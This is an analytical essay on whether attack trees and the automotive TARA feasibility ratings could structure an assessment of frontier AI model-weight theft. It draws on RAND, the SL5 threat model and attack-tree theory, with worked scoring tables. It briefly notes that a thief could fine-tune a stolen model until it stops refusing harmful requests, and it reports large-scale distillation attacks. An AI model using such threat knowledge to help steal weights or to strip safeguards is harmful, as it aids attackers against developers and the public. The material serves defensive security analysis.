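# Attack trees and automotive feasibility ratings applied to the theft of frontier AI model weights

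## Model weights, their theft, and the two methods

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A language model produces text by running its input through a long series of arithmetic operations, and the weights determine the output. The arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, is set before training and takes far less space to describe. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the model on their own computers without the developer's permission or knowledge. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, examines how developers of frontier models could prevent this. A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, and its weights fill terabytes.

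Two established methods might help organize the problem. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal down into the ways of reaching it. Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which carmakers use, includes a rating of how easily an attacker could carry out each attack.

### What a copy is worth

Training a frontier model costs far more than copying its weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. To reproduce such weights, a rival would need the chips, the data and the research behind them. A thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the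 structure of the weights. RAND put the 2024 cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

The thief also escapes supervision. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and has a reputation and a legal position to protect. None of this constrains someone with a stolen copy, who can also train the model a little further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

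It is less clear how much money a stolen copy would bring in. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding the layout of weights in the memory of AI chips, argues that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost and so destroy the original provider's advantage. In the informal blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts this, arguing that a state without a large stock of chips could not undercut the developer on price, that the weights reveal little of the research that produced them, and that few buyers would pay much for a stolen model if freely downloadable ones are only a couple of months behind. Banerjee sees more value in a model that its developer has not released and is using to speed up its own research. The *Threat Model* of the SL5 standard, a proposed standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, similarly states that more of a frontier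 model's value comes from internal use as developers approach automated research. *CloakLM* and Banerjee could both be right if the harm depends on which model is stolen and who takes it, in which case an analyst would have to rate the loss case by case.

Concern about theft is widespread among specialists. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The resulting list, ranked by importance, put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets first and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights eighth. Three of the authors work for a company that sells AI security services, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

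### Why theft cannot be undone

Stealing a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and the thief can duplicate the copy any number of times. A developer can replace a stolen password or repair a flawed program, but it can't alter files that somebody else holds by changing its own systems. RAND describes at least one leading model, and arguably two, as "irreversibly leaked", citing news reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. RAND adds that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

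Those were leaks, and outright theft is less well documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. In November 2026 the American company Fireworks AI disclosed that intruders had gained access to incomplete model weights belonging to some of its customers, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site. Access to partial weights of customers' models is far less serious than theft of a frontier model, and the account rests on the company's own statement. Still, the December 2025 finding needs checking before anyone repeats it.

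Distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, imitates a model without stealing its weights. The new model approximates the original's behaviour with different weights, and the imitator never touches the original file. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had used distillation on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. RAND includes distillation among its 38 kinds of attack because its scope covers mimicry of the weights as well as theft. Anyone drawing an attack tree would first have to decide whether its goal includes imitation, since the goal determines which branches belong in the tree.

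### Where the weights sit

RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect a model:

- training, where the weights come into being;
- the research environment, where staff fine-tune and study trained models;
- internal deployment, for the developer's own use;
- public deployment, where customers send requests over the internet and receive only the output;
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself.

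The weights' exposure differs considerably between training, public serving and deployment on a customer's premises. Training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters whose configuration the developer controls tightly, as *CloakLM* notes. A model served to the public is spread over rented chips, shared data centres and many locations, and its weights stay unchanged through millions of requests. When a model runs on a customer's premises, the developer depends entirely on someone else's security.

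Weights are discrete files, which helps the defender because a developer can gather them on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. RAND also observes that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights, so a developer can put a narrow interface in front of them. How far a company can restrict access in these ways depends on how widely it has to serve the model, and commercial pressure favors serving it more widely.

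### Listing attacks and judging them

Threat modelling means working out in advance how an attack on a system could go. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, a draft from the web standards body, describes it as building and recording a model of what a group is specifying, who or what is involved and what can go wrong. The work includes listing the ways an attack could happen and then judging how feasible each one is, two tasks that are easily confused.

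The *Threat Model* of the SL5 standard lists insiders, supply chain compromise, physical intrusion, network exploitation, side channels (signals that equipment gives off unintentionally) and hostile inputs to the AI system, but does not rate the feasibility of any of them. RAND's *Model Manipulation* rates difficulty as "moderate" and consequence as "high", but for a combined category of altering, replacing and stealing a model. It is a page of *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which gives general guidance to developers of all kinds of AI systems. The page bases its difficulty rating on the growth of open model repositories and poor checks on where a model came from. These reasons apply much more to tampering than to theft from a guarded data centre, so the combined rating is of little use for frontier weights.

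In a 2024 study, RAND researchers first compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, then asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker.

An attack tree is mainly a way to list possible attacks. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top, as the root, then breaks it down into ways of reaching it until the entries are concrete enough to assess. Branches join at an OR node if any one of them is enough, and at an AND node if all are required. For example, a burglar who wants to enter a locked office can force the door or obtain a key, so those two options hang from an OR node. If the office also has an alarm, the burglar must both get through the door and silence the alarm, so those two tasks hang from an AND node. An attack path is one set of actions that together reach the root. The diagram makes it easier to see where a single defence would block several paths, but it doesn't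 show how difficult they are until the analyst adds that judgement.

The vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), and *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) summarises its steps. The analyst identifies the assets that need protection, describes how someone could compromise them, and rates the resulting harm to road users. The analyst then works out the attack paths and gives each one a feasibility rating of very low, low, medium or high. Finally, the analyst combines feasibility and harm into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

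The two methods fit together because an attack tree supplies the attack paths that a TARA needs. Vehicle engineers already combine them. In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses language models to generate attack trees and risk evaluations from a description of a vehicle's components. In six assessment scenarios, they found that it outperformed experts who built the trees manually.

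### Has anyone applied them to weight theft?

It is unclear whether methods developed for locks, software and series-produced vehicles can structure an analysis of a few extremely valuable files, but there is a reasonable case for trying. The asset is well defined and the attacker's goal is easy to state. RAND also acknowledges that it assessed each kind of attack in isolation and left out the attacker's ability to "creatively string these attack vectors together". An attack tree might fill that gap, because its AND nodes record such combinations.

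The ratings are harder to carry over. A TARA deals with harm to road users from a product that a manufacturer builds in large numbers. A frontier developer may have a single model to defend, its opponents include the world's best-funded intelligence services, and it cannot recall stolen weights. RAND also considered two well-known catalogues of attackers' methods, MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS, but decided against structuring its list around them because it wanted to concentrate on weight theft and spare readers outside the security industry unnecessary terminology. Those reasons concern presentation and do not count for or against trees or TARA.

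Seven searches, three of the web and four of a preprint archive, found no published TARA of frontier weight theft and no full attack tree of it. Only one of the seven concerned TARA, so the evidence that no TARA has been published is weaker. Private analyses may well exist, since RAND notes that AI companies develop their own threat models and cannot responsibly share much of what goes into them. The searches did find lists: RAND's 38 kinds of attack, a short list in the SL5 standard, and a further 44 kinds of attack that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified for algorithmic know-how.

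The nearest published case comes from healthcare. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) drew attack-defence trees, which are attack trees with countermeasures attached, for a medical assistant built on a language model. The three roots are interference in medical procedures, leakage of health records and disruption of service. They rated the paths with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. Where no catalogued flaw matched a step, they wrote down their assumptions and scored those. Many threats ran through a few dominant paths and shared choke points, so a few well-placed defences made a marked difference.

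Weight theft is not one of the three goals. Learning the model's parameters appears only as a possible prerequisite for another attack. Nagaraja and Bahsi call their workflow domain-agnostic and say that an analyst can substitute other goals, assets and components. They may be right, but they demonstrate it on only one healthcare system, and a scale for software flaws has no obvious way to rate the bribery of an employee.

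Other work comes close. *MATRA* (2026) presents a method for building attack trees for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools, and applies it to an agent called OpenClaw. The root of each tree is a harmful impact, and the analyst fills in the branches from public threat catalogues and a diagram of how data moves through the system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) lists ISO/SAE 21434 among its references but adapts a different method. There are therefore attack trees for AI systems, feasibility scores for weight theft, and attack trees within automotive TARAs, but the searches found no work that combines all three.

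Without a worked example, the case has to rest on several kinds of indirect evidence, because none is enough alone. Formal theory can prove what follows from an attack tree and its numbers, but not that the tree is complete or the numbers correct. Standards documents set out what an assessor must do without showing that the resulting ratings predict anything. Experiments that rate the same attack under several schemes, or with several raters, come closer to testing this. Wide disagreement would count against the ratings, but agreement might only mean that the schemes or raters share the same mistake.

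Experts can know about attacks that never became public, which is partly why RAND interviewed 32 specialists, but their estimates are hard to check because those attacks are secret. Incident records are easier to verify, but they heavily overrepresent attackers who got caught. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an analyst who counted only public cases would underestimate the most capable attackers.

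## Formal theory: what an attack tree represents and what it can compute

### Opening a safe

The security specialist Bruce Schneier named and popularized attack trees. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explained the method to programmers with a tree for opening a safe. Engineers had already used the underlying idea in fault trees, which trace how failures of separate parts combine to bring down a system.

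Schneier (1998), in *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, a US patent, puts a cost on each way into the safe:

- Open the safe (OR): $10,000
  - Learn the combination (OR): $20,000
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from someone who knows it (OR): $20,000
      - Bribe that person: $60,000
      - Blackmail that person: $100,000
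      - Threaten that person: $20,000
      - Eavesdrop on a conversation (AND): $60,000
        - Listen to the conversation: $20,000
        - Get someone to state the combination: $40,000
  - Pick the lock: $30,000
  - Cut the safe open: $10,000
  - Persuade the installer to install it badly: $100,000

The nine entries with nothing below them are the leaves, and Schneier chose their costs for illustration. The other four costs follow from two rules. An AND node costs the sum of its branches, because the attacker has to pay for all of them. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, assuming the attacker chooses that one.

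The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree. Eavesdropping costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. The cheapest way to get the combination from someone is to threaten them, at $20,000, which is also cheaper than finding the combination written down. At the root, the attacker can learn the combination for $20,000, pick the lock for $30,000, cut the safe open for $10,000 or corrupt the installer for $100,000. Cutting is the cheapest, so breaking into the safe costs at least $10,000. If nobody could cut the safe, the minimum would rise only to $20,000, the cost of threatening someone for the combination.

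The 1999 article makes the same point about attacks that need no special equipment, the cheapest of which is a $20,000 bribe. Paying the employee more might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, the price of threatening the employee. The patent swaps the costs of bribes and threats, so threats are already cheaper and the pay rise would achieve nothing. The choice of defence therefore depends heavily on numbers that Schneier made up for the example.

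### A tree as a set of attacks

Schneier's description left some questions open, such as when two differently drawn trees mean the same thing. Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005) answered them by defining a tree's meaning as the set of attacks, or attack paths, that it describes. In one of its examples, an intruder can enter a building in three ways: steal a key and open the door, force the lock and open the door, or pick the lock and open the door.

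The set of attacks builds up from the leaves:

- A leaf stands for a single attack consisting of that one step.
- An OR node stands for all the attacks of all its branches.
- An AND node stands for every combination that takes one attack from each branch and merges them.

Schneier's attack tree for a safe has nine leaves but eight attacks, because eavesdropping uses two leaves. Mauw and Oostdijk proved that an analyst can flatten any tree into a plain list of attacks, and that two trees with the same list are interchangeable. Intermediate headings such as "Learn the combination" are therefore a convenience for the analyst and don't change the set of attacks.

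To calculate something from the tree, the analyst needs a value for each leaf, a rule for AND nodes and a rule for OR nodes. In principle, the AND rule gives a value for each attack and the OR rule then combines the attacks. However, the number of attacks can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. It is much quicker to work upwards node by node, as Schneier did. Mauw and Oostdijk showed that this gives the same answer if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. For costs, the condition is

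a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c),

which always holds. Paying for *a* and then for the cheaper of *b* and *c* costs the same as choosing the cheaper of the two complete packages.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, list the rules for several common measures:

| Measure | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost | smallest value | sum |
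| Minimum time, one step after another | smallest value | sum |
| Minimum time, steps in parallel | smallest value | largest value |
| Minimum skill | smallest value | largest value |
| Maximum damage | largest value | sum |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | largest value | product |

Some sensible questions fail the condition, such as Mauw and Oostdijk's example of what it would cost to defend against every attack. Blocking an attack's cheapest step is enough to stop it, so an AND node takes the minimum of its children's costs. The defender has to stop every attack, so an OR node takes the sum. Suppose an attacker needs step *a* and either *b* or *c*, and that blocking *a* costs 1 while blocking *b* or *c* costs 2 each. Working up the tree gives 1. Listing the two attacks separately gives 1 + 1 = 2, because the cost of blocking *a* is counted twice. A developer deciding where to spend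 a security budget faces this kind of question and cannot rely on the simple rules to answer it.

### Probability

The table's last row gives the probability of the single attack most likely to succeed. In an example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, a thief can get someone's PIN by stealing a notebook, with a 7% chance of success, or by intercepting transactions (95%) and exploiting weak encryption (1%). The second attack needs both steps, so its probability is 0.95 × 0.01, or just under 1%. Stealing the notebook is therefore the attack most likely to succeed, and the result is 7%.

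A defender may care more about the probability that at least one attack succeeds. If the branches are independent, the rules for two branches A and B are:

- AND: P(A) × P(B)
- OR: P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

For the PIN, the OR rule gives about 7.9%. In the patent, Schneier adds the probabilities at an OR node and says that this assumes independence, but addition is correct only if the branches can never both succeed. In the patent's example, picking the lock has a 70% chance of success and cutting the safe open has an 80% chance, which would add up to 150%. The correct rule for independent branches gives 94%.

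Independence is a strong assumption for a deliberate attack, because an attacker who lacks the skill for one technical task will probably struggle with others, and an organisation that is careless about one precaution may be careless about several. The patent also gives rules for dependent events, but they require the probability of one step given that another has succeeded, which is usually harder to estimate than the probability of either step alone.

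The probability that an attacker tries a method is separate from the probability that the method succeeds. Another version of Schneier's safe example gives a 25% chance that the attacker tries to learn the combination, 30% each for picking the lock and cutting the safe open, and 15% for corrupting the installer. These add up to 100% because the attacker chooses one method, but success probabilities need not. Mixing the two kinds of probability in one tree gives a meaningless result.

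### Where the leaf values come from

None of these rules helps find the values at the leaves. Schneier expected "painstaking research" to supply them, and Mauw and Oostdijk leave them to the analyst's creativity. Schneier also suggested that software might offer only rough values such as $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, since greater precision could be unrealistic.

The right leaf values also depend on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a book extract on attack trees, estimates costs for an attacker who hires other people for each task. A skilled intruder would have very different costs, and time might be a better measure. A single tree may therefore need several sets of leaf values, especially if the possible attackers range from amateurs to states. The five-factor score used for vehicles is one way to produce them.

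It is not always clear what a value in an attack tree describes. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti et al., 2025) points out that published trees mix actions, events, conditions and objects. One tree for an industrial control system has entries called "Incomplete sensors" and "Database". An analyst can assign a cost or skill level to "Database", and the software will combine it with the other values, even though it is unclear which attacker action it describes.

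### Order, defences and shared steps

The steps under a plain AND node can happen in any order. Later researchers added a sequential AND node, or SAND, whose steps must succeed from left to right. Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017), in *Is my attack tree correct?*, use one for an intruder who must unlock one room, unlock a second, and then enter it. Order matters most for calculating time. A two-hour step and a three-hour step take three hours in parallel but five in sequence. A set of steps alone doesn't describe an attack with ordered steps, so Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also record which steps must finish before others can start.

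In attack-defence trees, such as those Nagaraja and Bahsi drew for their medical assistant, an active defence blocks the node it is linked to, and the attacker may have branches for defeating that defence. The trees can therefore show what a defence protects and what it depends on. Oliveira and colleagues consider the extension very useful, but note that defence nodes can be as ambiguous as the nodes they protect.

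Shared steps cause more trouble for the calculations. In a strict tree, each node has one parent, but in practice the same step often helps with several subgoals. Drawing that step once, with several parents, turns the tree into a graph. Schneier's patent already allowed this, as did Mauw and Oostdijk. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) defines attack trees as graphs from the outset, built from smaller components.

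Calculating an attack tree's minimum cost from the bottom up can count a shared step twice, as Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show with an example. An attacker has to reach two subgoals. Step *a* or *b* is enough for the first, and *b* or *c* is enough for the second. The costs are 3 for *a*, 2 for *b* and 4 for *c*. Step *b* is the cheapest way to reach each subgoal, so the bottom-up total is 2 + 2 = 4. But doing *b* once reaches both subgoals, so the true minimum is 2. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) describes the same double counting for damage.

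In Mauw and Oostdijk's definition, a step may occur more than once in an attack, so 4 would be the correct answer under that definition. Which definition is appropriate depends on whether the attacker has to repeat the step for each subgoal, in which case it should count twice, or can reuse its result, in which case it should count once. The analyst has to determine this before any software can give the right answer.

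Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding the smallest successful attack in a graph with shared steps is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large graph. Their own algorithm converts the graph into a binary decision diagram, which represents the combinations of steps that succeed. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the size of the diagram, which can be exponentially large in the worst case but is usually compact in practice. They left graphs with both shared and ordered steps as an open problem.

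Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that the quick upward calculation remains correct for minimum skill, and for minimum time when steps run in parallel, even if branches share steps. For example, an attack requires only as much skill as its most demanding step, so counting a step twice doesn't change the result.

### Does a tree list every route?

An attack tree can enumerate only the attacks that its builder put into it. *SynAT* (2026), a paper on extracting attack trees from online security discussions, states more broadly that attack trees "can enumerate the possible attacks" on a system. *ThreatForest* (2026), which uses AI agents to generate trees, uses the more careful term "modeled attack surface" for the paths in all its trees together.

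Schneier called his attack tree for a safe incomplete and warned that there is "always the chance that you forgot about an attack". The patent suggests adding leaves for unknown attacks under the OR nodes, with a cost that the analyst sets low after a brief search for attacks and high after a long one. This is candid, but the resulting number measures the analyst's effort more than the strength of the safe.

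In *Attack Trees*, a chapter of a textbook on threat modelling, Shostack (2014) notes that an analyst might miss an attack such as pouring liquid nitrogen on a safe and hitting it with a hammer. Schneier's tree has no branch for this. Shostack adds that nobody can know how many branches a node should have, so it is not obvious when the tree is finished.

If an attack tree is missing a branch under an OR node, the calculated minimum cost can be too high but never too low. If freezing the safe cost $5,000, for example, Schneier's figure of $10,000 would be twice the true minimum. A missing requirement under an AND node makes an attack look cheaper than it is. Missing branches are more dangerous for a defender because they make the target look safer than it is.

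Several researchers have tried to make the construction of attack trees more rigorous. According to *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022), analysts had until then justified how they broke attacks down "only by reviews". Audinot and colleagues instead compare the tree with a formal model of the system. Their example is a building with two rooms, two locked doors, a window and a camera. The model records where the intruder is, which keys they hold, which doors are locked, whether the window is open, and whether the camera is on or has seen them. A computer can then check whether the subgoals in the tree match the ways the intruder could move through the building.

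*Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023) describes how software can search a system model exhaustively for attacks and then arrange them in a tree. *Attack Trees in Isabelle* (2018) contains a computer-assisted proof of completeness, meaning that a valid attack tree exists for any goal the attacker can reach in the model.

These guarantees apply only to the model. The intruder in Audinot and colleagues' building uses doors or a window because the model contains no other way in. Shostack's tree for entering a building also includes going through a wall with a sledgehammer or an axe, a route that checking against the first model would never find. A similar guarantee for a company would require modeling its employees and suppliers as well as its computers, and listing everything a person might do is much harder than listing the states of a door. Audinot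 and colleagues also found that, in their experience, the task was too complex and too large for fully automatic generation.

The best argument for attack trees is that they make omissions easier to notice. Schneier recommends having somebody else add whatever they can think of to the tree, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Shostack argues that a tree leads analysts to ask specific questions, such as how someone could open a safe without the combination. He also advises them to mark attacks as impossible instead of deleting them, so readers can see that somebody considered them.

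Shostack's review of another diagram supports this. The security specialist Ivan Ristić had drawn a branching map of threats to SSL, a protocol for encrypting internet traffic. Shostack noticed that it had an entry for secure implementation on the user's side but none for the server's side. Ristić's arrangement of the branches made the gap visible. Mauw and Oostdijk's definition discards that arrangement, so two trees can be formally equivalent while one is much easier to review.

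This is good evidence that trees can help reviewers, though it comes from only one case. The help depends on a reviewer who knows enough to notice what is missing, and on a shared understanding of the diagram. Oliveira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that two people working separately on the same scenario would draw completely different trees. Shostack reports a related difficulty from a team that studied attacks on elections. The team tried and failed to sort the threats into a tree as a group, and individuals had to do it instead.

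### When many branches need the same step

Gaining a credential, such as a password or an access card, is a typical shared step because it can open several routes. If those routes are alternatives under an OR node, the simple calculation still gives the correct minimum cost, since the attacker follows only one route and pays for the credential once. If the attacker needs several of the routes together, the calculation counts the credential's cost once for each route and overestimates the cost of the attack.

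When calculating probability, steps shared between branches cause errors even if the branches are alternatives. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of gaining a credential, and ten branches each require that credential plus their own further step, which has a 90% chance of success. Each branch then has a 9% chance of success. An analyst who treats the branches as independent will calculate a 61% chance that at least one succeeds. But all ten fail if the attacker doesn't get the credential, so the true probability is just under 10%. Adding more such branches would push the calculated figure towards 100%, while the true probability would stay below 10%.

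Protecting the credential makes every branch that needs it harder, but it raises the minimum cost of the whole attack only until a route that doesn't need the credential becomes the cheapest. To see either effect, the analyst has to record that the branches use the same credential, not just similar ones. RAND's list of attacks on model weights has no AND or OR structure, so it can't show that branches share a credential.

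A mistake about a shared step likewise affects every branch that depends on it. If the analyst overlooks an easy way to get the credential, all of those branches will look too difficult, however carefully the analyst has estimated the remaining steps.

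## The automotive standard: how an attack path is rated

An attack tree needs a value at every leaf, but the theory of attack trees does not supply these values. The car industry has a published procedure for assigning them in ISO/SAE 21434, a standard written by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineering association SAE International. The standard was issued on 31 August 2021 and covers only electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles, according to SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021). *Automotive Hardware Attacks* explains that UN Regulation No. 155 requires a vehicle-level risk assessment for the approval of a new vehicle type, which gives carmakers a strong reason to carry out such assessments.

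The standard covers what to do but not how to do it, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023). For example, an assessor must rate feasibility on four levels but can choose the method. The best-known scores appear in Annex G, which contains guidelines but no requirements.

### Assets, threats and harm

Before the TARA begins, the analyst describes the "item", a set of components that performs one function of the vehicle, such as braking. The description covers the item's boundary, its behaviour, its components and connections, and any security assumptions, for example that messages are encrypted.

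The analyst then identifies the assets. The final draft of the standard, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2021), defines an asset as an "object that has value, or contributes to value". An asset has properties worth protecting, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. Losing one of them can lead to a damage scenario, a harmful consequence for a road user. In Abouelnaga and Jakobs' example, the asset is the data sent to the brakes, the property is its integrity, and the damage scenario is a high-speed collision after unintended full braking.

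Analysts next identify threat scenarios, which are the possible causes of such a loss. For example, an attacker might send forged messages to the brakes' control unit. Analysts find these scenarios in group discussions or with a checklist such as STRIDE, which covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

The analyst rates the impact of each damage scenario in four categories. Pickford, Attale and colleagues, in *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*, set out the criteria, which come to roughly this:

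| Impact | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Death, or life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival | Catastrophic for the road user | A core vehicle function fails or is impaired | Serious and irreversible |
| Major | Severe injuries with probable survival | Substantial, but the road user can recover | An important function fails or is impaired | Serious, but perhaps reversible |
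| Moderate | Light or moderate injuries | Inconvenient | A function partly degrades | Inconvenient |
| Negligible | No injuries | No real effect | No noticeable effect | No real effect |

Pickford and colleagues take the highest of the four ratings as the overall impact. All four categories measure harm to road users, so a loss that falls only on the manufacturer does not count unless the manufacturer adds a category for it.

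### Where attack trees come in

The analyst now has to find the attack paths. The final draft defines an attack path as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario", which is close to Mauw and Oostdijk's definition of an attack. Abouelnaga and Jakobs write that an analyst can work down from the threat scenario, for instance with an attack tree, or work up from known weaknesses in the components. Attack trees are therefore optional at this step. The root of such a tree is a threat scenario, so a vehicle with many threat scenarios needs many trees.

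EVITA, a European research project that published its method in 2009, built its risk analysis around attack trees. Each tree has fixed layers, with the attacker's general goal at the top, then the specific objectives that would achieve it, the methods for reaching each objective, and the attacks on individual assets at the bottom. EVITA rates harm and feasibility separately within the same tree. It rates harm at the level of objectives, where it becomes clear who would suffer. It rates feasibility at the level of asset attacks and carries the result up to the methods.

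Ordinary attack trees don't show the harm an attack causes. In *Risk Assessment Graphs*, Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023) reviewed 33 graphical methods for analysing attacks and found none with everything a full risk assessment needs. They write that most risk assessors work with large tables, which make it hard to see how risks are connected. They propose a graph that adds countermeasures and consequences to the attack steps, and combine it with ISO/SAE 21434 and a railway specification.

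### Three ways to rate feasibility

An attack path's feasibility rating is high if the attack takes little effort, medium if it takes medium effort, low if high effort, and very low if very high effort.

Annex G describes three ways to determine the rating. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting) notes that all three are recommendations, but says assessors should treat them as the state of the technology, so a company that uses another method needs a better reason than that the standard allows it.

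In the attack-vector approach, the feasibility rating depends only on how remotely someone can launch the attack. The rating is high for an attack over a wide network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access. The software company itemis says in its glossary entry *Attack Feasibility* that this approach suits early and rough assessments.

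A second approach borrows the exploitability formula from CVSS, the scale for software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges the attacker needs and U for whether another person has to do something. Each has a fixed set of values, and easier conditions have higher ones. For an attack that needs physical access, V is 0.20. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* shows that even with the easiest values for everything else, the result is

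8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91.

A physical attack always rates very low, because its result never exceeds 1.05, the upper limit for that rating. An attack over a network can score up to 3.89. The formula works best when the analyst already knows of a specific flaw, because CVSS describes flaws and not whole operations.

The third approach, attack potential, adds up points for five kinds of effort. It is the most detailed of the three and can give a physical attack any rating. According to itemis, it is also the most common choice early in a vehicle's design.

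### The attack-potential score

The table below uses the scores given by Pickford and colleagues and by Röttgermann and colleagues. The grade definitions follow Abouelnaga and Jakobs's summary of EVITA.

| Factor | Grade | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 week | 0 | Time to find a weakness and carry out the attack |
| | Up to 1 month | 1 | |
| | Up to 6 months | 4 | |
| | Up to 3 years | 10 | |
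| | More than 3 years | 19 | |
| Specialist expertise | Layman | 0 | Has no particular knowledge compared with a professional |
| | Proficient | 3 | Knows how the system's security behaves |
| | Expert | 6 | Knows the underlying algorithms, hardware, tools and attack techniques |
| | Multiple experts | 8 | The attack needs experts in different fields |
| Knowledge of the item | Public | 0 | Anyone can obtain the information |
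| | Restricted | 3 | Organisations share it with each other under control |
| | Confidential | 7 | It stays inside one organisation |
| | Strictly confidential | 11 | Only a few individuals have it |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Access is readily available, with no time limit |
| | Easy | 1 | Up to 1 day of access and up to 10 targets |
| | Moderate | 4 | Up to 1 month of access and up to 100 targets |
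| | Difficult | 10 | More than 1 month of access and more than 100 targets |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | The attacker already has it |
| | Specialized | 4 | The attacker can get it without much effort |
| | Bespoke | 7 | Someone has to make it specially |
| | Multiple bespoke | 9 | The attack needs several kinds of specially made equipment |

The analyst chooses one grade for each factor, adds the five scores and looks up the total:

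| Total | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| 13 or less | High |
| 14 to 19 | Medium |
| 20 to 24 | Low |
| 25 and above | Very low |

The highest possible total is 57, so the four ratings divide the range very unevenly. A path that needs an expert (6) and confidential information (7) but nothing else scores 13, which still counts as high feasibility. The only factor that can lower the rating from high by itself is time, and only if the attack takes more than three years.

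Published versions of the elapsed-time scale conflict. *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, which cites Annex G of the 2021 edition, gives 0 points for up to one day, 1 for up to one week, 4 for up to one month, 17 for up to six months and 19 for anything longer. EVITA has the same limits but gives 10 points for up to six months. Röttgermann and colleagues label their table "I.7", but the annexes in the final draft end at H, so their scale may come from an earlier draft. However, Pickford and colleagues give almost the same scale and refer readers to the standard's annexes.

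This difference can change the rating. A five-month attack scores 4 on the scale in the table and 17 in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*. If the other four factors add up to 8, the totals are 12, which is high feasibility, and 25, which is very low. An analyst should check the purchased text of Annex G before scoring and state which scale the assessment uses.

Röttgermann and colleagues often saw companies use HEAVENS, another automotive method, which leaves out elapsed time and scores only the other four factors. Its developers reasoned that elapsed time mostly follows from those four, since an attack that needs rare skills and special equipment will usually take longer.

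### A copied car key

Pickford and colleagues apply the score to ten published attacks on vehicle hardware. In one of them, researchers had shown that a thief could duplicate the electronic key of a Tesla Model X and drive the car away. The scores are:

| Factor | Grade | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 week | 0 | No separate reason given |
| Specialist expertise | Proficient | 3 | Building the device takes specialist skill, but using it takes much less |
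| Knowledge of the item | Restricted | 3 | Building the device takes detailed knowledge of the key, but using it does not |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 | Owners regularly park in public places |
| Equipment | Bespoke | 7 | The hardware is difficult to acquire |
| **Total** | | **14** | **Medium feasibility** |

The impact is rated moderate for safety and operation and major for finances and privacy, so the overall impact is major. Safety is rated above negligible because losing a car in a remote place could lead to an injury.

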